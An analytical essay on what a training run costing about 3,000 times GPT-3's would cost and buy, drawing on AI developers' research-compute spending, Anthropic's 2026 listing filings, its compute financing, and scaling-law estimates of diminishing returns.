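Companies' total spending on research compute is easier to find than the cost of a training run, and much larger. Denain and Wu (*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, 2026) compared the two at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. They took the two Chinese companies' research compute spending from their listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the operations needed to train each released model, assuming rents of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and chips that mostly ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed. Developers pay for training before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

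| Developer and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Final runs, as a multiple of GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 104 |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 7 |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 6 |

OpenAI's final training runs for several models, including GPT-4.5, cost about $500 million in total. The other $4.5 billion went to experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computing operations than of the spending.

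MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family, its share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the calculation still counts the research that went into those models.

These shares suggest that a project with a $13.8 billion final run would cost more than the earlier estimate of $30 billion, which came from multiplying the cost of the final run by 2.2. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs. At that ratio, a developer would spend $144 billion on research compute for $13.8 billion of final runs. The 2.2 multiplier, from Cottier and colleagues, covers only the compute that went into developing a particular model, while a company's yearly total also covers ideas that failed and research for models years away. A developer that already knew what to build might manage with $30 billion, but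 one that had to find out the way OpenAI did in 2024 would need several times more.

A company that follows others should be able to skip some of the search. It can read their papers, train on their models' outputs or learn from them that something is possible. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax fits this account, since Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities. Z.ai does not fit, because it also trails the frontier but its share for final runs is close to OpenAI's. Data from three companies, with wide margins of error, are not enough to determine how much a follower saves.

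### What Anthropic's accounts show

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) filed with the American market regulator, disclosed the finances of a frontier developer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier.

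Anthropic did not publish how it divides its compute between research and customers, so Tom's Hardware estimated the split by subtraction. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and serving free users at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The $5.93 billion is a minimum because the calculation treats the whole cost of serving customers as compute. It also covers more than the research compute in the table above, since it includes employees' use of Claude for other work, such as writing contracts or invoices.

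The $5.93 billion Anthropic spent on research compute in six months is about 120 to 590 times the $10 million to $49 million for all of GPT-3's compute. Dividing it by the $4.6 million for GPT-3's final run gives almost 1,300, but that compares all of Anthropic's research compute with a single run. If Anthropic divided its research compute as OpenAI and MiniMax did, its final runs in those six months cost between $570 million and $1.3 billion in total, or 120 to 290 times as much as GPT-3's final run.

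Spending has risen steeply since. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports from an amended filing that compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the figure for all of 2023 at $433 million. If research still took two thirds of the spending, it was receiving about $26 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic could have paid for most of the $30 billion programme within a year by giving up nearly all its other research.

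OpenAI is larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* put its reported cloud bill for 2025 at more than $15 billion, and its commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion. In 2024, nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending went to research. The same share in 2026 would be about $37 billion, enough for the $30 billion programme. If a tenth of that research spending went to final training runs, as in 2024, those runs would together cost about $3.6 billion, less than 1,000 times the cost of GPT-3's. At least one developer can therefore afford the 3,000-fold run, though no one is known to have attempted it.

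Enough chips for such a run also exist. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the power capacity that OpenAI has disclosed into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At the October 2026 rent of $2.74 an hour, $13.8 billion pays for 5 billion H100-hours, or about four months of all that capacity. OpenAI would have to turn away its customers during the run, so the rent understates what it would cost the company.

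### Comparison with big science and with capital spending

A project costing 3,000 times as much as GPT-3 is no longer small by Gwern's comparison with big science. Totals for public projects cover years of work and every failed attempt, so the $30 billion for the whole programme is the right figure to compare with them. That figure still leaves out staff costs, which the public totals include.

| Project | Approximate cost | Compared with the $30 billion programme |
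|---|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider | $9 billion | About a third |
| ITER, the fusion experiment | More than $20 billion | At least two thirds |
| Manhattan Project | $28 billion | About the same |
| Apollo programme | $257 billion | Almost nine times as much |

The Apollo figure comes from the Planetary Society and is in 2020 dollars. The Manhattan Project and collider figures are the ones Gwern used. Estimates for ITER vary widely, partly because member countries contribute components instead of cash. American consumer prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so in today's dollars Apollo would cost more than $300 billion and the Manhattan Project about $35 billion.

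Governments paid for all four of those projects, and only Apollo cost far more than a large company now spends on equipment. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together had $230 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Their capital expenditure over the first nine months of the year equaled 2.3% of American output, though some of the building is abroad. Analysts expect the total to be well over $1 trillion in 2027.

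At that pace, five and a half days of spending would equal $13.8 billion. Buying the hardware for the run instead of renting it would cost nearly $140 billion, or about eight weeks of spending.

The companies intend most of this equipment for renting to customers, running their own services, and advertising and search, not for training frontier models. Their budgets show that the industry could supply the hardware for a 3,000-fold run. Whether anyone will pay to use it for one depends on how the developers finance themselves.

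### Revenue and the bills to come

So far revenue has grown faster than the cost of compute. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

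In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45% to $17 billion, but its compute costs rose by 77%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after its first quarterly operating profit, of $974 million. According to the Tribune, Anthropic attributed the loss to $5 billion of short-term compute, at much higher prices than its long contracts, and $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation programme. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit. The expensive compute is a result of the chip shortage, and Anthropic expects to buy more of it.

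Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, but this is a poor guide to whether it can pay its bills, because $94.3 billion of it is an accounting charge. Anthropic has issued notes that investors can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value along with the company, and accounting rules record that rise as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

Anthropic's commitments matter far more. By the time of the amended filing, it had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It expects to incur about half of this, $447.5 billion, before December 2030. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September. At the third-quarter pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would be slightly less than that,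 at $68 billion.

Press accounts differ on when Anthropic took on these obligations. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes $417 billion of them as a deal signed on 31 December 2025. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* reports that Anthropic took on that sum after the end of 2025. The second account fits better with figures from Tom's Hardware, which show minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rising from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

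Many of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Under such contracts, it owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036. The main exception is an agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, which either side can end on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027.

A company has to order compute years ahead. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, said early in 2026 that if it plans for tenfold growth in revenue and gets fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Growth of 45% in a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.4 if it continued for a year.

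### The stock market listing

Before Anthropic's share sale, investors had worried for weeks in October about high valuations and heavy spending, and OpenAI had put off its own listing until the next year. Investors were not much more confident by the day of the sale. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, had fallen 4.4% in a week.

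Investors still ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. Anthropic set the price at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, the sale raised $81.3 billion, of which Anthropic received about $79.4 billion and its founders the rest. The shares opened the next day at $111.50. Newspapers called it the largest listing ever, although SpaceX had raised $86.2 billion in June, counting the extra shares its bankers had an option to sell.

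The proceeds would pay for the $13.8 billion run more than five times, or the $30 billion programme more than twice. This is strong evidence that at least one developer can pay. It is weaker evidence that investors would fund such a run for its own sake, because they were buying a share of all Anthropic's future profits, and most of the money will go to compute that serves customers or to many smaller experiments. The new shareholders will also have little say in how Anthropic spends the money, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust with no financial stake will choose a majority of the directors.

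### Lenders and the companies behind them

Developers can also use money that others borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's TPU chips and the rest for data centres.

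The chip deal works as follows.

1. Investors led by the firm Apollo lend money to a company that exists only for this transaction.
2. That company buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines.
4. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

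Investors charged 5.75% interest on the $24 billion in loans that Broadcom promised to support and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it did not. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year. Epoch AI calls this an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because the loans with the lower rate also have first claim on any repayment.

Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. Lenders still charged 7.75% interest at one of the sites, Lake Mariner. Epoch AI suspects the rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's promise.

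Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The case supports this for the next year or two, and later deals support it too. On the day of Anthropic's first filing, Broadcom announced another chip financing of $63 billion. But only 13% of the chip debt exposed investors to Anthropic's credit risk without Broadcom's backing. The case is at least as much evidence that lenders trust Broadcom and Google as that they trust Anthropic.

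The machines are also imperfect collateral. If they lose 28% of their value a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed for owned hardware, they will be worth 52% of their price after two years. A loan repaid evenly over five years would still have 60% outstanding at that point. Old chips hold their value in a shortage, which keeps lenders safe, but if demand for AI collapsed, rental prices would fall and the machines would lose value just when Anthropic was most likely to miss a payment.

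### Suppliers who are also investors

Several of Anthropic's backers also earn money from its spending on compute. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add $15 billion, and that Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion. Both companies rent compute to Anthropic, sell Claude to their own cloud customers for a fee, and offer competing models. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic rents from several providers, agreed to buy $10 billion of stock in the listing.

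Critics call these deals circular, because a supplier's investment can return to it as revenue and make demand look stronger than it is. But this can explain only part of the boom. Even if Amazon and Google made every conditional payment, they would invest about $76 billion, a third of the $224.5 billion that Anthropic must pay them. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue does not come mainly from its backers. Although 48% of it in the first half of 2026 passed through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the businesses that buy Claude there pay with their own money.

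More seriously, the same companies would lose money in several ways at once if demand for AI slumped. If Anthropic could not pay, Google would lose rent and the value of its shares, and might have to honour its promises to the data centres' lenders. Broadcom would have to cover chip loans while orders for new chips fell. A supplier's support therefore protects lenders well if only Anthropic is in trouble, but less well if demand for AI falls generally.

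The suppliers have less spare cash than they did. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Understanding AI reports that it now has at all of them except Microsoft. This is a first for Google in its 22 years as a public company. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* puts Alphabet's shortfall for the quarter at about 92 billion kronor, or roughly $9 billion.

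A profitable company can easily borrow such a sum. In 2025, people usually answered fears of a bubble by saying that these companies were paying for their data centres out of profits. But several of them now depend on outside capital, so higher interest rates or nervous lenders could slow them down.

### How large a slowdown the money could survive

Anthropic has hardly spent its investors' money so far, but its largest payments are still ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, takes a confident view of the company's accounts in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), noting that it had raised $141 billion since its founding and still held $131 billion, and that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver, which is 1.5 times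 Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter pace.

A simple test is to suppose that Anthropic's growth stops dead. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and the listing brought this to about $211 billion. Revenue stays at $68 billion a year. Costs other than compute, without the donation charges, stay at about $23 billion. That leaves $45 billion a year for compute, and over the four and a quarter years to the end of 2030 Anthropic could pay

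$211 billion + 4.25 × $45 billion ≈ $402 billion

towards commitments of $447.5 billion. It would be about $45 billion short, which it could cover by drawing on its $15 billion bank credit line and the further $77 billion that Amazon, Broadcom and Google have agreed to lend in convertible notes, if the conditions of those loans still allowed it. It would also have spent all its savings, with another $448 billion of commitments still to come.

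If revenue instead fell by half and other costs stayed the same, the shortfall would be about $190 billion, and Anthropic could not pay without new investors or easier terms. Cancelling the SpaceXAI contract would reduce the shortfall but probably not eliminate it. The test leaves out taxes, interest and any further short-term compute, so it is a rough guide at best. It suggests Anthropic could survive several years without growth, but not a long, deep fall in revenue.

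Revenue could fall even if people kept using AI, because competitors could force prices down or customers could switch to cheaper models. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so losing one or two would hurt. The risk has also spread beyond professional investors. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for members of the public.

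OpenAI has a larger compute budget but has published no comparable accounts, so outsiders can't run the same test on it. A company with less cash or heavier losses would reach its limit sooner. Smaller developers don't have budgets on this scale. MiniMax's annual spending on research compute would cover 1% of the $13.8 billion run.

The future growth of spending is less certain than its present level. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, in You's estimate. Fourfold growth would take Anthropic from $40 billion a year to about $160 billion by late 2027, but it has committed to $69.8 billion in payments over the next twelve months. Short-term purchases will add to that, but they would have to be enormous to sustain the old rate. Epoch AI also points out that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so accelerating compute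 production further would require dramatic changes to the economy. If developers kept to OpenAI's old ratio of research to final runs, slower growth would delay a final run costing 3,000 times as much as GPT-3, but a developer could still put more of its existing budget into one model.

If customers left in a slump, Anthropic could train a very large model more cheaply than during the boom, for as long as it had the money to keep paying its suppliers. Its contracts require it to pay for much of its capacity whether it uses it or not, so the chips those customers had been using would be free for research at almost no extra cost. The same contracts make a deliberate pause expensive. After the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over the safety of new systems, but Anthropic has already agreed to pay about $5.8 billion a month over the coming year.

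## Estimating what a thousandfold larger budget buys

Whether $13.8 billion is a good price for a training run depends on how much better the model would be than GPT-3. Scaling laws can predict how far the model's error would fall, but they don't directly predict what the model could do, which is what a buyer wants to know.

### The 2020 formula

Researchers measure prediction error as loss. For each token in a text the model has not seen, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token and drop the minus sign. The loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

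Brown and colleagues found that loss followed a simple curve from models with 100,000 parameters up to GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of training compute, which gives a loss of about 1.73. Gwern calculated in 2020 that a thousand times as much compute would give a loss of 1.24, and 3,000 times as much would give 1.18. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 18% would have a loss of 1.73. The probability is 29% for a loss of 1.24 and 31% for 1.18.

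Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10%. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of writing fell along with loss on the training text. But it is hard to say what a model with a loss of 1.24 could do that GPT-3 could not, and Gwern answered "I don't know" to the same question.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, uses the test scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions to estimate how well larger models would perform. It plots the scores against each model's loss and extends the trends to the losses that scaling laws predict for those models. Scores in most categories rose at similar rates, but on arithmetic and unscrambling words they hardly moved at first and then rose quickly. The post predicts that most scores will follow an S-curve, which is hard to extrapolate before it starts to flatten, so its forecasts for the largest models are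 rough guesses.

### A formula with a floor

The 2020 formula cannot hold forever. It lets the loss fall towards zero, but nobody can predict every word of a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a minimum loss to the results of more than 400 models:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor of the text would have. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from too little training.

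With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model only on fewer tokens. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same training schedule for every model, which made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length.

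Under the new estimate, a model of GPT-3's size needs about 4 trillion training tokens to make the best use of its compute, far more than the 300 billion GPT-3 was trained on.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60% for Gopher, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. GPT-3 had scored 43.9%, and a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla beat that forecast more than a year early with less than twice GPT-3's compute. This was only one comparison at full scale, but it shows how much a score can rise without a much larger budget.

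The balance between parameters and data has held up better than the published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results by reading the positions and colours of dots in a chart. The original formula fitted them badly and called for about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. A new fit to the recovered data gave about 20 tokens per parameter and raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82:

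loss = 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

For GPT-3, this gives 1.82 + 0.06 + 0.13 = 2.01. This total is not comparable with the 1.73 from the 2020 formula, because the two teams used different text and divided it into tokens differently. The 0.19 above the floor is more informative, and about 70% of it is due to too little training data.

### How to spend the $13.8 billion

At 2020 prices, $13.8 billion buys 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. The table uses the corrected formula to compare three ways of spending it.

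| Plan | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge GPT-3 in the 2020 proportions | 60 trillion | 2.6 trillion | 0.068 |
| Balance parameters and data | 3.2 trillion | 49 trillion | 0.042 |
| Halve the balanced model and double its data | 1.6 trillion | 98 trillion | 0.043 |

Following the 2020 proportions would leave about 60% more avoidable error than the balanced plan and produce a model nearly 20 times as large, which would cost far more to run.

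The balanced plan needs 160 times as much text as GPT-3 had. In 2020, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* put the largest public collection of web text at slightly more than 1 trillion tokens and estimated that developers could find at least ten times as much given a strong enough economic reason. The balanced plan needs nearly five times that larger amount. A developer would probably have to spend part of the budget on finding, cleaning or creating text, which would leave less for chips. Hoffmann and colleagues expected larger collections to help only if their quality was high.

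Cheaper chips make this problem worse. At October 2026 H100 rental prices, $13.8 billion buys about 23,000 times GPT-3's compute. The best use of that compute would be to train a model with 9 trillion parameters on 130 trillion tokens. The loss above the floor would fall from 0.042 to 0.029.

A company that expects many customers would do better with the third plan. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text so that it costs less to run. Halving the model's size roughly halves the compute per answer, and here it raises the loss by only 0.001. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern predicted that models which use all their parameters for every token would grow no larger than Google's PaLM, and that developers would instead train models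 of that size more fully.

### What each tenfold increase buys

The next table applies both formulas to larger budgets at 2020 prices. The corrected formula assumes the best balance of parameters and data, so its prediction in the first row is slightly better than the real GPT-3's result.

| Multiple of GPT-3 | Price of the run | Loss, 2020 formula | Loss, corrected formula | Part above the floor |
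|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.6 million | 1.73 | 1.99 | 0.175 |
| 10 | $46 million | 1.55 | 1.93 | 0.116 |
| 100 | $460 million | 1.39 | 1.89 | 0.077 |
| 1,000 | $4.6 billion | 1.24 | 1.87 | 0.051 |
| 3,000 | $13.8 billion | 1.18 | 1.86 | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | $46 billion | 1.11 | 1.85 | 0.034 |

Returns diminish quickly by either formula. With the corrected formula, the first tenfold increase in budget costs about $7 million per 0.01 reduction in loss, the second about $106 million, and the third about $1.6 billion. Each tenfold increase is thus about 15 times less cost-effective than the one before, and is worth buying only if small reductions in loss become much more valuable as models improve.

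The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), arguing that the scaling laws that inspired the rush to build larger models describe very poor returns, even though AI systems were improving quickly.

Estimates of the returns depend heavily on the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Gwern's estimate that halving GPT-3's loss would take 2.2 million times as much compute assumes that there is no floor. By the corrected formula, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute. This is the fairer measure of what the money achieves, because it counts only the loss that more compute can reduce.

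These forecasts become unreliable at the scale in dispute. Besiroglu and colleagues give the floor a standard error of 0.03, almost as large as the 0.042 that would remain above it after the 3,000-fold run. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on other collections of training runs. Its errors far outside the fitted range were three times as large as inside it in one collection and six times as large in another. The balanced plan calls for a model 200 times as large as the largest in the original experiments, which had about 16 billion parameters.

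### Estimating returns from published papers

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, made the best-known forecast that progress would become too expensive. They went through 1,058 papers on five tasks: classifying images, finding objects in them, answering questions, picking out names in text, and translation. Many of the papers did not report their compute. For those that did, Thompson and colleagues plotted error rates against compute and fitted a power law:

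compute ∝ (1 ÷ error)^k

Thompson and colleagues also derived a minimum for k. An estimate's error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as much data. They assumed that a network needs more parameters than training examples and must therefore grow with the data. Halving the error then takes at least four times the data and four times the parameters, which is 16 (2⁴) times the compute, so k is at least 4.

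The measured values of k were much higher. Counting the operations in one pass through the network gave a k of 9 for ImageNet (95% interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error took 2^9, or 512, times as much compute. Estimating total training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the running time gave a k of about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for the other three tasks. At 50, halving the error takes about a million billion times as much compute.

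The best ImageNet system had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. From these exponents, Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching a 5% error rate would cost $100 billion, and reaching 1% would cost 10²⁰ dollars. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well, and under that curve reaching 5% would cost 10¹⁹ dollars. They gave these figures to show how much more efficient the methods would have to become, and did not expect anyone to pay such sums.

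The $100 billion forecast matches the exponent of 14. With an exponent of 9, the same target would take about 1,800 times as much compute and cost roughly $2 billion. Two measures of compute for the same task therefore give costs that differ by a factor of about 50. The paper also repeats the mistaken cost of the Evolved Transformer search as an example of extreme spending.

Gwern dismissed the study in a footnote because it inferred scaling from results scattered across dissimilar papers instead of from controlled experiments. This is a serious flaw because the papers differ in their network designs, training data and goals, and their developers often weren't trying to get the most from their compute. Compute explained 43% of the variation in ImageNet results, so those other differences could have distorted the slope substantially.

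Thompson and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They also estimated the best result available at each level of compute, which reduces the influence of inefficient models, and got an even higher exponent, 11. But this estimate does not separate the effect of compute from that of newer methods, because later models usually used both more compute and newer methods.

Gwern also called their curves "serious overestimates", but the evidence for this is weaker. In the terms that Thompson and colleagues used, the 2020 formula for language models has an exponent of 1 ÷ 0.048, or about 21, so the clean curves Gwern preferred imply that costs rise more steeply than the ImageNet study found. Subtracting the floor from the loss lowers the exponent to about 5.6. Error rates on images and loss on text are different quantities, so neither exponent can be used to correct the ImageNet forecast,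 but the controlled experiments still show diminishing returns.

### Why small budgets might catch up

Neil Thompson later helped extend the argument from the cost of progress to the value of being ahead. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that developers with small budgets will approach the leaders' performance, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially.

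1. Loss falls towards a floor as compute grows. The formula is loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155), with C in FLOP.
2. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, so even a fixed budget buys the equivalent of 3.9 times as much compute each year.
3. The leading developer also raises its spending 3.6-fold a year, while the small developer stays at $1,000.
4. Both approach the same floor. The leader gets close first and then has little left to gain, so the gap between them must eventually shrink.

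With these numbers, the gap peaks at about 0.20, a little over three years after the budgets were equal. After ten years, the leader spends about 340,000 times as much as the small developer, but the gap has fallen to 0.09. With the exponent researchers used before Chinchilla, the gap peaks after about ten years.

The same formulas can compare a developer that spends $13.8 billion with one that spends GPT-3's reference price. In 2020, spending 3,000 times as much would have lowered the loss by 0.17. By 2026 it would lower it by 0.05, because the smaller developer could buy most of the improvement that had once needed a huge budget. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. For these two developers' models, the judge would need about 15 tokens in 2020 and 54 in 2026.

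People who only want to use a model catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the price of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget soon pays for the best model available. They found some support for this in public scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens moved closer to the overall leader over time. When they instead compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap held steady or grew. Cheap models are often distilled from expensive ones, so their progress may depend on somebody else paying for the large training run.

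The conclusion about training rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that better algorithms help small and large runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also led by Gundlach, found later the same year that small runs had gained much less than large ones. If that is right, models trained on a $1,000 budget improve more slowly than predicted, and the gap takes longer to close.

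The other assumption is that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their model may fail when developers create new training data or use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. A model trained this way can learn skills that are rare or absent in human writing, so the floor for predicting human text does not limit it. They also note that a small advantage can decide a contest, so a slightly better trading program might take most of the profit.

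### Small errors and long tasks

A model's abilities can improve a lot while its average loss barely changes. Gwern gives the example of a sentence that calls a woman named Janelle "he". Any reader would notice the mistake, yet Gwern estimates that learning to get such pronouns right would lower the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Learning arithmetic also barely lowers the average loss, because arithmetic affects few tokens in a large collection of text.

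*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes a related argument about long tasks and tests models on an artificial one. In the simplest case, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task it can complete half the time is

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, n is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. From 99% to 99.9%, the length of task the model can manage grows tenfold, but a test that scores one step at a time would show a gain of less than one percentage point. *Meek Models* similarly finds that developers with large budgets keep their advantage for longer when it requires up to five correct answers in a row.

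This is a good reason not to judge a model by its loss alone, but the returns to extra compute still diminish unless longer tasks are worth far more than their length suggests. Suppose errors per step fall in proportion to the loss above the floor. A compute budget 3,000 times larger would then cut them about fourfold, so the model could handle tasks about four times as long. Doubling the length would take 49 times as much compute.

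A program that can finish a week's work without help may replace an employee, while one that fails after a day needs someone to check it constantly. The calculation could be wrong in either direction. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than the calculation predicts, and one that builds on its mistakes will fall short. The errors that ruin long tasks may shrink faster or slower than the average loss. Only tests on the tasks themselves can show how accurate the calculation is.

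### Why rising scores do not settle the question

Measured capability kept rising through 2026. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on it in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier.

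These results are evidence against claims that progress had stopped or that low scores in 2020 marked a permanent limit, but they are weaker evidence about what a larger training budget buys. The cost of the largest final runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the index would also rise steadily if each tenfold increase in spending added the same number of points. The index has no natural unit either, so 14 points may be worth more in practice at some levels than at others.

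Over the same period, developers also improved their training data and used more reinforcement learning, especially on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. They let models reason for longer before answering, which uses compute on every question and isn't included in the cost of the training run. A higher score may come from any of these changes, and comparing one year's best model with the next can't separate their effects.

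The clearest reason for caution is that OpenAI made a better product in GPT-5 without a larger training run. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a larger model released earlier in 2025. The largest available run was therefore not OpenAI's only way to improve, and probably not its cheapest, though a model with GPT-5's methods and a larger budget might have been better still.

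### Testing the next tenfold increase

A developer considering a run ten times as expensive as its last can test the case for it before paying. The cheapest way to start is to train a series of small models with the same methods and kind of data, changing only the compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. This avoids the main problem with pooling results from published papers. The developer can then fit a curve to the smaller runs and check whether it predicts the result of the largest run already completed.

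The forecast's error has to be smaller than the improvement it predicts. The corrected formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.026 between 100 and 1,000 times GPT-3's compute. If the curve missed the loss of the last large run by 0.03, the developer could not use it to distinguish a useful gain from none. The developer would do better to try a run two or three times as large, then fit the curve again.

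To relate loss to useful work, the developer can then give the same series of models tasks that customers would pay for, including long ones, and record how often each model completes them without help. If the success rate rises smoothly as loss falls, that would support a forecast for the larger model. If every model fails, the test shows little about the larger model, because success may appear suddenly, as it did with GPT-3's arithmetic. Public tests are a poor substitute when their questions may be in the training data.

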